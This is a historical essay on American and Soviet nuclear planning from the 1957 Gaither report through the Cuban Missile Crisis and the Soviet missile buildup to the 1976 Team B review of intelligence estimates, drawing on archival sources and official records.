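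For Period D, the panel expected "a continuing race between the offense and the defense", with endless moves and counter-moves. The balance would be so unstable that a temporary technical advance could let either country come near to annihilating the other. The panel concluded from the timetable that it was very important to keep seeking a dependable agreement to limit armaments.

The same appendix expresses fear of the Soviet Union and, two pages apart, fear of a catastrophe for both sides. The first fear governed the spending, as every item in the budget was meant to deter, survive or defeat a Soviet attack. Arms control talks cost little, so money alone is an unfair measure of how much the panel cared about them. But none of the panel's recommendations that the National Security Council sent to government departments for comment concerned arms control. The panel foresaw an arms race in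 the 1970s in which neither side could risk falling behind, yet it did not discuss how Moscow might respond to 600 American ICBMs in 1963.

### Two claims about the report

Neither the main text nor the timetable of the report predicts a particular number of Soviet missiles, although the panel is often said to have done so. The panel wrote that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959. Two months later, the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, prepared for a discussion of the report, listed a possible Soviet force of 100 ICBMs by late 1959 among the facts on which the panel had relied. It cited the latest National Intelligence Estimate for mid-1959 as the earliest possible date. The number probably came from the intelligence agencies. Leaving it out did not make the panel's warning more accurate,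 since the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, well into the supposed period of greatest danger.

The second claim, made by the Joint Committee on Defense Production in its foreword to the 1976 printing, is that the panel "entirely neglected" the potential of arms control. As written, this is wrong, because the main text, as well as the appendix, addresses the subject. It suggests that a stronger free world might have a better chance of getting Russia to agree to "safe arms control and regulation". The committee was closer to the truth about the panel's priorities, because the panel named no weapon to limit and no terms to offer, and it wanted to build the missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union restricted by treaty in 1972.

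### Eisenhower's response

Gaither presented the conclusions to Eisenhower on 4 November, three days before the full council met. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower thought American forces were stronger than the panel had indicated. Overseas bases gave SAC room to disperse and let the United States and its allies threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for five years, and thought the truly critical period would come at the end of that time. The pace of Soviet deployment was much closer to his forecast than to the panel's.

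Eisenhower agreed that SAC should disperse and that defence spending would have to rise above $38 billion. But he disliked "government by crisis", and he thought Americans would accept a heavy burden more readily for a couple of years than indefinitely. He also said that against an enemy able to inflict 50 per cent casualties, there was in reality no defence except to retaliate.

At the National Security Council meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower asked whether the panel's programme would require government controls on the economy, which his administration had abolished. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) also records the objections of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state. Dulles pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest territorial gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was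 at its height, and had made none of note since acquiring a large nuclear force. He argued that the struggle was also economic and political, and that the United States could lose it by spending too much on weapons and shelters. He still wanted to keep a deterrent at all costs.

Afterwards Sprague privately told Eisenhower and a few officials how few SAC aircraft could have taken off in time on a recent day. According to the briefing note for January, 157 bombers, about a tenth of the force, were on alert and able to leave within the assumed warning time. The Defense Department planned to raise this to a third, or 515 bombers, by mid-1959.

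That note also shows that the departments rejected only one of the report's 26 recommendations outright, the blast shelters for SAC. They accepted some and reduced, slowed or postponed many others. The Defense Department now planned 130 ICBMs by mid-1963, more than the 80 the panel had found in its plans but far short of the 600 it recommended. The department also planned 120 intermediate-range missiles, half what the panel wanted, and had money for three Polaris submarines while it studied whether to build more. It is hard to judge how much of this was due to the panel, because Sputnik had also created pressure for more missiles.

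### The argument over shelters

The council discussed the shelters on 16 January 1958. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, argued for a programme costing $22.5 billion, or about $125 a person. He said it might save 50 million people and would strengthen deterrence by showing that the country could survive a war.

Nearly everyone else had doubts, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Dulles feared that Americans would lose confidence in deterrence and that allies without shelters would feel abandoned. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that if completed shelters would deter an attack, as Hoegh argued, the Russians might decide to strike before the shelters were complete. Vice President Richard Nixon supposed that 60 million people would die without shelters and 40 million with them,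 and thought the United States would be finished either way.

Eisenhower's main objection was similar. If each country destroyed the other, the result would be "two wounded giants doing nothing", and civilisation might take more than a century to rebuild. He thought shelters made sense only if active defences could first reduce the damage to a level society could survive. The council declined to start the programme and asked for further study, including research on shelters.

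Eisenhower and Nixon described a catastrophe that more preparation would not make tolerable. This view helped to stop an expensive civil defence programme, but it did not lead them to limit weapons. At the same meeting, the council agreed to keep its main emphasis on retaliatory forces and active defences, and scheduled reports on whether to order more missiles. Dulles remarked that perhaps the United States and the Soviet Union should sign a disarmament agreement under which neither would build shelters, but nobody took up the suggestion.

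### The leak and what came later

Eisenhower ended the meeting of 7 November by wondering aloud how long its contents would stay secret. About six weeks later, on 20 December, The Washington Post published an account by its reporter Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that the panel saw the United States in the gravest danger in its history. The government did not declassify the text until January 1973, so for fifteen years most people knew the report only through leaks and hearsay, without the passages on arms control or the panel's admission that none of its specific figures for Soviet forces could be precisely known.

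The Joint Committee on Defense Production judged that the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes beyond a slight increase in defence spending. That judgment understates the changes already under way in January 1958. The committee credited the Kennedy administration with securing money for many of the weapons the panel had wanted. The administration's 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone exceeded the panel's figure of 600 ICBMs. Kennedy also asked for large sums for fallout shelters, but Congress refused.

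## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Soviet buildup that followed

On 21 October 1961, a month after the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force, Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, on the American nuclear lead. He told an audience of business leaders that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed excerpts, contains his main claim that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. According to a news report reprinted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he added that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Soviet boasts.

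Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that the speech was meant to convince Moscow that the administration would meet any threat to West Berlin. Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to give up their rights there. The speech was also meant to persuade European allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. Kennedy read the text in advance, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk changed parts of it before clearing it. In another interview, for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric called the speech the culmination of a series in which he, McNamara and Nitze made the American lead public.

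Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had. They learned from the speech that Washington knew too, so Khrushchev could no longer pressure the West with missiles he did not have. Gilpatric's comparison could also alarm them, because if American forces could do so much damage after absorbing an attack, they could do far more by striking first, and the Soviets had very few ICBMs that could survive such a strike. Gilpatric said that the United States did not seek to settle disputes by violence, but Soviet planners also had to consider what it could do. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on the draft, later accepted some of the blame, writing in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022) of "greasing the skids" toward the missile crisis.

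### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, where Fidel Castro had taken power three years earlier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had pointed towards Turkey during a walk by the Black Sea and asked why the Soviet Union could not have bases close to America, since the United States was deploying Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev later said he wanted the missiles to protect Cuba and to equalise "what the West likes to call 'the balance of power'".

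The second reason makes sense numerically. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States, and in mid-1962 it had only 38 ICBM launchers. Soviet planners intended to send 24 medium-range and 16 intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. This would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles that could hit American territory, at a small fraction of the cost of 40 new ICBMs.

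Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States in 1978, thought cost was a major reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. In *Breaking with Moscow*, a memoir excerpt published in Time, he denies that the Soviet military proposed the plan. He says the generals disliked quick fixes and wanted to build up ICBMs and other strategic weapons over many years until they reached parity with the United States. Khrushchev had promised Soviet consumers a better life and did not want to pay for such a programme, so, in Shevchenko's account, he imposed the Cuban plan on the generals.

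Khrushchev also had good reason to fear for Cuba. In April 1961 the Kennedy administration had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and the CIA kept trying to overthrow Castro. The Soviet expedition included about 40,000 troops with anti-aircraft missiles and coastal defences, suited to defending an island. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove the nuclear missiles if the United States promised not to invade.

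But defending Cuba did not obviously require missiles that could reach Washington. One speaker in *Mikoyan talks*, looking back from the Gorbachev years, argued that six regiments of Soviet troops would have been enough, because the Americans would never have dared to attack them. This may be too confident. Still, fear for Cuba can account for the troops and the anti-aircraft missiles, while the choice of long-range missiles, and the secrecy in which Khrushchev sent them, are easier to explain if he also wanted to reduce the American lead. Gilpatric's speech had made that lead public about seven months before Khrushchev decided, though there is no way to tell whether he would have acted without it.

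### The crisis

On 14 October 1962 a U-2 photographed missile sites in Cuba with launching positions for 24 medium-range and 12 intermediate-range missiles, according to Commentary's twentieth-anniversary essay *The Missiles of October*. Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret, considered bombing the sites or invading the island, and settled on a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Soviet ships avoided challenging it, while the United States assembled an invasion force of 100,000 men in Florida and put its bombers on alert. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, and his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet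 ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed. On 28 October, in a letter quoted in the Institute of Current World Affairs' *Dateline Moscow*, Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union.

### From the letters to the test ban

In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev compared the crisis to a rope with a knot of war tied in it. If he and Kennedy both kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either to undo. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky, 1987* (1987), Fyodor Burlatsky, a former adviser to Khrushchev, said that Khrushchev had begun to feel the threat of a nuclear attack by both sides, wanted to avert it at any cost and wrote to produce the same feeling in Kennedy. Burlatsky also said that no nuclear warheads had been in Cuba, but Soviet officers later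 disclosed that there had been many. Despite that error, the letter itself supports his account of why Khrushchev wrote it.

Both leaders feared a shared catastrophe, and they acted on that fear over the year after the crisis. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said that if total war broke out again, "no matter how", the two countries would be the main targets. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and promised that the United States would not resume tests in the atmosphere unless another country did.

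Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, officials had needed hours to encode, send, decode and translate a letter, and Khrushchev had his final message broadcast on the radio to save time. The hotline reduced the risk that a government would act on an old message or a misunderstanding, but it did not limit any weapons.

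The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The crisis was one cause of the treaty, but the three governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. Kennedy also had a reason to help Khrushchev against more militant communists. In a television interview in December 1962, he said that the United States was better off with Khrushchev's view of the world than with China's.

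### What the treaty left free

The treaty permitted underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The negotiators had hoped for a complete ban but could not agree on how inspectors would tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Americans wanted at least seven. The negotiators avoided the dispute by banning only explosions that could be detected from a distance.

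The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to restrict weapons designers because it allowed underground tests. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, an extensive programme of these tests to win their support, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the treaty. The ban protected people from fallout and slowed work on very large bombs, but it did not limit how many bombers, submarines, missiles and warheads the superpowers could build, or stop them from testing missiles in flight.

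### The Soviet missile programme

Soviet cables published by the Cold War International History Project confirm that Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated the details of the Cuban settlement with John McCloy, Kennedy's representative, and Adlai Stevenson, the U.S. ambassador to the United Nations. Kuznetsov reportedly warned McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The story comes from the American side of a private conversation, and its wording varies.

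Shevchenko is a better source for the sentiment, because he heard Kuznetsov express it himself. He recalled the usually calm Kuznetsov declaring emotionally that "we would never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis". In later years, Shevchenko wrote, whenever anyone in Moscow opposed building up nuclear forces, someone was sure to answer, "Remember Cuba?" This fear of humiliation by a stronger rival differs from the fear in Khrushchev's letter about the knot.

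In April 1962, before the crisis, the Soviet government authorised the R-36, a heavy missile that Americans called the SS-9. In March 1963, five months after the crisis and a little over four months before Soviet leaders signed the test ban, it authorised the UR-100, or SS-11. This was a smaller missile that factories could produce cheaply in large numbers and crews could keep fuelled in its silo for years. The two missiles became the core of the Soviet missile force. Flight tests of the UR-100 began in 1965, and both missiles entered service from late 1966, after Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power.

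The Soviet force grew from 209 launchers in the mid-1960s to 1,254 missiles of the newer types alone by 1970, according to a table from Soviet archives that Podvig reproduced in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The American ICBM force had stopped growing in 1967, at 1,054.

American officials did not expect the Soviet buildup. After years of overestimates, the intelligence agencies forecast in October 1963 that Moscow would have only 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. Their estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, is reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. It predicted the smaller missile well, saying it might be ready in silos in 1966 or 1967. But the agencies underestimated the number of launchers because they saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to match the United States. In April 1965 McNamara told a magazine that Soviet leaders had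 "decided that they have lost the quantitative race".

### Did the crisis cause the buildup?

The dates of approval allow a first test. The table combines them with Podvig's figures for 1970:

| Missile | Approved | Number in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (SS-13) | April 1961 | 40 |
| R-36 (SS-9), including an orbital version | April 1962 | 232 |
| UR-100 (SS-11) | March 1963 | 982 |

More than three-quarters of these missiles were UR-100s, a type the Soviet government approved after the crisis. This fits the claim that humiliation in Cuba led to the buildup but is far from proving it. The United States put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in October 1962 and was planning hundreds more, so Moscow had reason to want a cheap missile it could build in large numbers even if it had never sent anything to Cuba. Approving the design was also a separate decision from ordering a thousand copies.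 Without the UR-100, Soviet leaders could have ordered more R-36s.

Soviet planners seem to have been rethinking their programme before October 1962. In their 1963 estimate, American intelligence agencies called 1962 "a year of reappraisal". All 18 identified ICBM complexes dated from before December 1961, and construction had paused during the summer and autumn of 1962. The agencies attributed the pause mainly to technical problems with the missiles then in production, and they could not tell exactly when Moscow had made its new decisions. The crisis may have changed the outcome of the review, but it did not start it.

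Shevchenko's account fits this sequence. He says the military wanted parity before Cuba, but Khrushchev resisted because of the expense. The crisis then discredited the cheaper alternative, so the generals won the argument and Khrushchev "had to forget butter". That last claim is too simple, because a year after the crisis American agencies thought Khrushchev was arguing more strongly for spending on the civilian economy, and the largest deployments came under his successors. Shevchenko was a diplomat who took no part in decisions about missiles, so he could report more about what people in the Foreign Ministry said about Cuba than about how the leadership settled the number of silos.

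Former Soviet officials gave a different explanation in interviews for a Pentagon study after the Cold War. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the study concluded that the defence industry did much to drive the increase in numbers, and that American analysts exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they missed the industry's role. If that is right, missile designers and factory managers would have pushed for large orders whether or not there had been a crisis, and "Remember Cuba?" was a useful argument on their behalf. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded. Retired officers had an obvious motive for blaming industry, and industrialists still needed political leaders to approve their budgets.

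The missiles the Soviet Union built also suggest that surviving an American attack was not its main worry. Podvig, working from archives, found that the silos of the UR-100 and R-36 were extremely vulnerable, with none able to withstand a blast pressure above 30 pounds per square inch. He concludes that this force effectively restricted the Soviet Union to striking first. A government mainly concerned with survival would have spent more on strong silos and quiet submarines, and had fewer missiles as a result. Soviet leaders did not begin moving to a force that could survive and retaliate until after a bitter dispute at the end of the decade. Until then, they had a large number of missiles that Americans could count, which would help in a confrontation like the one over Cuba but would give both sides reason to fire early in a war.

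The crisis probably strengthened the Soviet military's existing case for parity and weakened Khrushchev's resistance to paying for it. It may well have made the buildup faster and larger. The evidence does not support the claim that, without the crisis, the Soviet Union would have accepted a few hundred ICBMs while the United States had a thousand.

### Two lessons in each capital

American officials also disagreed about the lesson of the crisis. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, contrasts his view with McNamara's. McNamara thought both sides had seen how close they had come to nuclear war and had no incentive to risk it again. Decades later, the Arms Control Association reports, he told a conference on the crisis, "We're damn lucky to be here." Nitze thought Khrushchev had retreated because the United States had stronger nuclear and conventional forces, and that it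 needed to stay stronger. He considered McNamara's limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles a mistake because Moscow had promised nothing in return.

Nitze and the Soviet generals therefore agreed about what had decided the crisis. McNamara and several of Kennedy's other advisers gave more credit to the ships, aircraft and troops around Cuba. "Non-nuclear forces were our sword, our nuclear forces were our shield," McNamara told NATO ministers in early 1963. Commentary's essay suggests that this view made it easier to believe that Moscow would accept being behind in missiles. During the crisis, the United States had more than five times as many ICBM launchers and more than eight times as many intercontinental bombers as the Soviet Union, as well as overwhelming local superiority. The outcome therefore could not show which advantage had mattered more, and Soviet leaders had no reason to assume that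 the missiles were irrelevant.

Khrushchev and Kennedy each saw reasons for both restraint and buildup. In December 1962 Khrushchev told communists who accused him of cowardice that the American "paper tiger" had atomic teeth. He also wrote in his memoirs that Cuba had shown him the importance of long-range missiles. Kennedy used part of his American University speech to say that spending billions of dollars on weapons was still essential to keeping the peace. The test ban did not force either leader to choose, because it banned the explosions that frightened the public but did not limit the missiles that each government wanted to build.

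## The Team B exercise of 1976

American intelligence agencies continued to underestimate the Soviet ICBM buildup after their low forecast of October 1963. Garthoff gives several of the forecasts along with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had:

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
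| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In 1964 even the Air Force expected no more than 900 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1970. U.S. intelligence agencies assumed in 1965 that Soviet leaders wanted only a satisfactory deterrent. In 1972 the superpowers agreed, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), to freeze the number of launchers. The Soviet Union then began replacing its missiles with more accurate ones, many of which carried multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs).

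In the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974, Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that secretaries of defence had given Congress since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low. He was answering the many critics of military spending who believed that exaggerated estimates drove the arms race, because the United States armed against an imaginary threat and Moscow then armed in reply.

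His comparison refuted the idea that the agencies always exaggerated, but he began with 1962, just after the missile gap, when they had exaggerated enormously. The low forecasts showed that the agencies were wrong to expect Moscow to settle for fewer missiles than the United States, but they revealed little about Soviet aims. Moscow might have wanted to win a nuclear war, to avoid another humiliation like Cuba, or simply to keep its missile factories busy.

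### How the panels came about

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens, also thought the estimates too low. Its members included Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, a 1978 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, traces the exercise to August 1975, when the board's chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

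The organisers set up three outside panels, or B Teams, to work from the same data as the government's analysts. One studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and another Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Its other members included Daniel Graham, a retired Army general, and the political scientist William Van Cleave. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official of the government's arms control agency.

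In the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The analysts' task was to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. The panel had at most twelve weeks and admitted that its report suffered from haste.

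At their first meeting, on 18 August 1976, the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". According to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), they also agreed that the estimates wrongly assumed the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The panel's full library of documents was not due until five days later. Most members had followed Soviet affairs for years, but they had settled much of the answer before they reviewed the evidence together.

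### From hardware to intentions

The panel began by observing that the agencies got most of their evidence about the Soviet Union from satellites and listening posts, which revealed much more about weapons than about the reasons for building them. To make sense of the weapons, analysts had to assume some purpose behind them. The panel argued that analysts who did not examine this assumption would fall back on their own values, an error it called mirror-imaging.

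Team B thought American analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. In its view, because most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too, and concluded that Moscow mainly wanted a reliable deterrent, would be satisfied with equality, and would like to spend less on weapons and more on consumers.

CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review by the staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies, accepted much of this criticism. The agencies had assumed that each side wanted only to be sure it could destroy the other in retaliation, so they expected Soviet leaders to be content with rough parity. The staff thought that Soviet military writings might have corrected this view. The Soviet missile forces had grown out of the artillery, where commanders wanted as many guns as possible,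 and analysts who knew this might have expected Moscow to seek more than parity.

The panel replaced the agencies' assumption about Soviet aims with its own account, citing Soviet military writings that treated war, including nuclear war, as a continuation of politics that one side could win. It argued that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their officials, because otherwise the officials would not know what to do. Russia's history of conquest and the Soviet government's reliance on force at home seemed to support taking the writings literally.

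The panel judged Soviet statements inconsistently, treating aggressive ones as sincere and cautious ones as propaganda. Soviet spokesmen sometimes told Western audiences that nuclear war would destroy both sides, but the panel dismissed this as an attempt to influence foreigners. It also discounted cautious Soviet behaviour. It conceded that Moscow had usually backed away from confrontations with the United States, but attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to disappear as Soviet strength grew.

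The panel also played down the idea that Soviet leaders armed because they felt insecure. Yet it explained their offensive outlook partly by their fears, citing the German surprise attack of 1941, doubts about the population's loyalty, and a belief that whoever struck second in a nuclear war would almost certainly lose. A government with these fears might prepare to strike first without wanting a war.

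China was another case that fit the panel's argument poorly. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union increased its forces facing China from 15 army divisions to more than 50 after relations between the two countries broke down. The panel pointed out that Moscow had done this without weakening its armies in Europe. It concluded that other countries' actions did not deflect Moscow from its long-term plans, even though the new divisions were a response to China.

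### What the weapons seemed to show

The panel then looked at Soviet programmes one by one and argued that they made most sense when considered together. New Soviet ICBMs were becoming more accurate and could carry much heavier warhead loads than American ones. American intelligence had identified more than 700 Soviet military command posts and similar sites strengthened against nuclear attack. The Soviet Union was also building shelters and training civilians to evacuate its cities. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war, survive it and dominate the world afterwards.

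Shelters are weak evidence that a country is preparing to win a nuclear war. The Gaither panel, for which Nitze had also worked, had recommended American shelters partly as a deterrent. Team B valued the Soviet civil defence effort at about a billion dollars a year and called it an "unmistakable clue" to Soviet plans for nuclear war. It did not explain why Soviet shelters could not also be meant as a deterrent.

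American analysts raised their estimates of Soviet military spending after a source who had seen the military budget for 1970 reported that it was twice what they had thought. This seemed to strengthen the panel's case, and the panel inferred that the armed forces had almost first call on Soviet resources. The new figure was good evidence that Soviet leaders would accept a heavy burden. But analysts already knew roughly how many missiles and aircraft the Soviet Union had, because they could count many of them in photographs. If the same weapons cost twice as much, Soviet industry was less efficient than analysts had supposed.

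At the meeting of 8 September, the members disagreed about why the Soviet Union was building these forces. Graham said Moscow was preparing to fight a war, with deterrence as a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war. He thought they wanted enough nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from using its own, so they could exploit their stronger conventional forces in Europe.

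In its final report, Team B wrote that Soviet leaders gave high priority to being able to win a nuclear war and might think this was within reach. If they could not achieve it, the panel wrote, they would seek an advantage large enough to use their local superiority without fear of American nuclear weapons. The panel thought a threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

### The missing submarine detector

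American missile submarines were the main obstacle to a Soviet victory. Even a perfect strike on bombers and ICBMs would leave the submarines at sea, able to destroy Soviet cities. Since 1971 the agencies had judged that the Soviet Union could not solve the problem of finding the submarines in the open ocean. In 1975 they gave it little chance of doing so within the next ten years.

The panel called this forecast far too confident. Soviet scientists had been working since the mid-1960s on ways to find submarines without using sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or the traces it leaves in the water. The United States had done little similar research and did not fully understand the Soviet work. The panel found the absence of a working system after so much investment "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some systems that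 American intelligence had not recognised.

The suspicion that Moscow had a secret detector was very hard to refute. Finding a detector would have confirmed it, and finding nothing was taken to suggest that the detector was hidden. The more money Moscow spent without visible results, the stronger the case for a secret success would become, even though a failing research programme would have looked the same.

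The panel could have named evidence that would count against its suspicion. The US Navy knew where its own submarines were, so it could have checked whether Soviet ships and aircraft came near them more often than chance would explain. Analysts could also have looked for unusual equipment on patrol aircraft and for exercises, since crews need practice with a new sensor. Several years without any of these signs would not have ruled out a secret detector, but it should have made one seem much less likely.

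The panel had a reasonable point about certainty. It asked for a neutral scientific review and concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. However, one of its examples was an American device that doubled the range of magnetic detection to a mile or more. The crew of an aircraft carrying it would still need to know roughly where in the ocean to look. The CIA staff review rejected the charge of mirror-imaging in this case. It found that the agencies had openly discussed the differences between American and Soviet methods and reached their conclusion by analysis.

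The members were more careful about missiles on a depressed trajectory, a low flight path that would give American bombers less warning. In a September discussion, Graham said that the agencies could reasonably expect to detect Soviet tests, and warned against making them prove a negative. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, replied that they had little to gain from concealing this one. The final report has no separate paper on the subject.

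### Missile accuracy and the official estimate

Roland Herbst told the other B Teams on 9 September that his accuracy panel believed the guidance instruments on the newest Soviet missiles were better than the official estimates assumed. But he said that one could not work out a missile's accuracy from its design, and that nobody had data on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19, the two types that would matter most in the later argument about American silos. American experience with Minuteman showed that a guidance system could turn out better or worse than its designers expected.

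After the challenge, the agencies reduced their estimate of the Soviet missiles' CEP from about 470 metres to about 400, which made American ICBMs look much more exposed. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 470 metres. Its chance of doing so is 50 per cent with a CEP of 470 metres, but about 62 per cent with a CEP of 400 metres and the usual scatter of shots. If an attacker aims two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos, the number that survive falls from about 250 to 150. However, Soviet records that Podvig later examined showed that the missiles then in service were less accurate than either estimate.

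In December 1976 the agencies completed their estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76. They accepted that Soviet leaders had aims beyond deterrence and wanted to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war. But they doubted that the leaders expected to be able, within ten years, to devastate the United States without being devastated themselves. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who thought the estimates had been much too mild, said the new position was that the Soviets might be trying for a war-winning capability but could not be sure it would work.

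The two documents therefore agreed more than the dispute between their authors suggests. They differed mainly over how close Soviet leaders thought they were to superiority. The panel's view was also an old one inside the government. Garthoff notes that the Air Force's 1960 dissent about Soviet aims reappeared in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years.

A report in the New York Times on 26 December claimed that the outsiders had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found this incorrect. The agencies had already said in 1975 that Moscow might want some form of superiority, and had warned that Soviet missiles could pose a major threat to Minuteman in the early 1980s. The CIA staff attributed the gradual change in tone to continual reappraisal of the evidence.

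### The Senate review

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It approved of the board's decision to bring in outsiders and found the two technical panels the most useful, because their members and the government's analysts had learned from each other. It was more critical of the panel on objectives. The organisers had chosen members with a narrow range of views, which the committee thought had predetermined the result. The panel had also spent much of its time criticising old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one.

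The agencies had made mistakes as well. They had sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents, and their own discussion of Soviet objectives was too short to be useful. Leaks to the press then gave the public a garbled and one-sided account, and the committee could not establish who was responsible.

The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Critics and defenders of Team B have both sometimes used the review as a verdict on it. Wallop's point is a strong objection to doing so, because whether a panel is balanced does not determine whether its conclusion is correct.

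Senator Gary Hart considered the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to make the official estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics to find out why earlier estimates had failed. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. His comparison justifies the choice of members better than how people used their report, because readers need to know when a report argues for only one side.

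The panel recommended that a new team of outsiders challenge the estimates, perhaps every two years, and that nobody be allowed to revise the team's report. The committee also wanted outside critics, but from a wider range of opinion. The panel influenced the argument over Soviet aims, though it did not recommend any weapons. Moynihan observed in 1978 that its view of Soviet ambitions had moved within a year "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Several members, including Pipes and Nitze, continued to argue for that view in public. Both men also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for a stronger defence.

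### How the claims fared

After the Cold War, Garthoff judged that nearly all of the panel's specific criticisms of the estimates had been wrong, and that its corrections had consistently made the threat appear larger. Anne Cahn, who had worked at the arms control agency under President Carter, reached much the same conclusion when the government released the panels' reports in the early 1990s. Both had disagreed with the panel's members about arms control, but many of their examples can be checked.

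The Backfire bomber is one of the clearest examples of the panel's overestimates. The panel thought that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfires by early 1984 and could use them against the United States if they refuelled in flight. Cahn put the actual number in 1984 at 235. The CIA had argued that the aircraft was mainly for targets around the edges of the Soviet Union, and Garthoff confirms that the Soviet Union eventually deployed it that way. No Soviet system for finding American submarines across the open ocean ever appeared. The panel also wrote in 1976 that Soviet forces had yet to feel any economic restraint, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed sharply from about that year.

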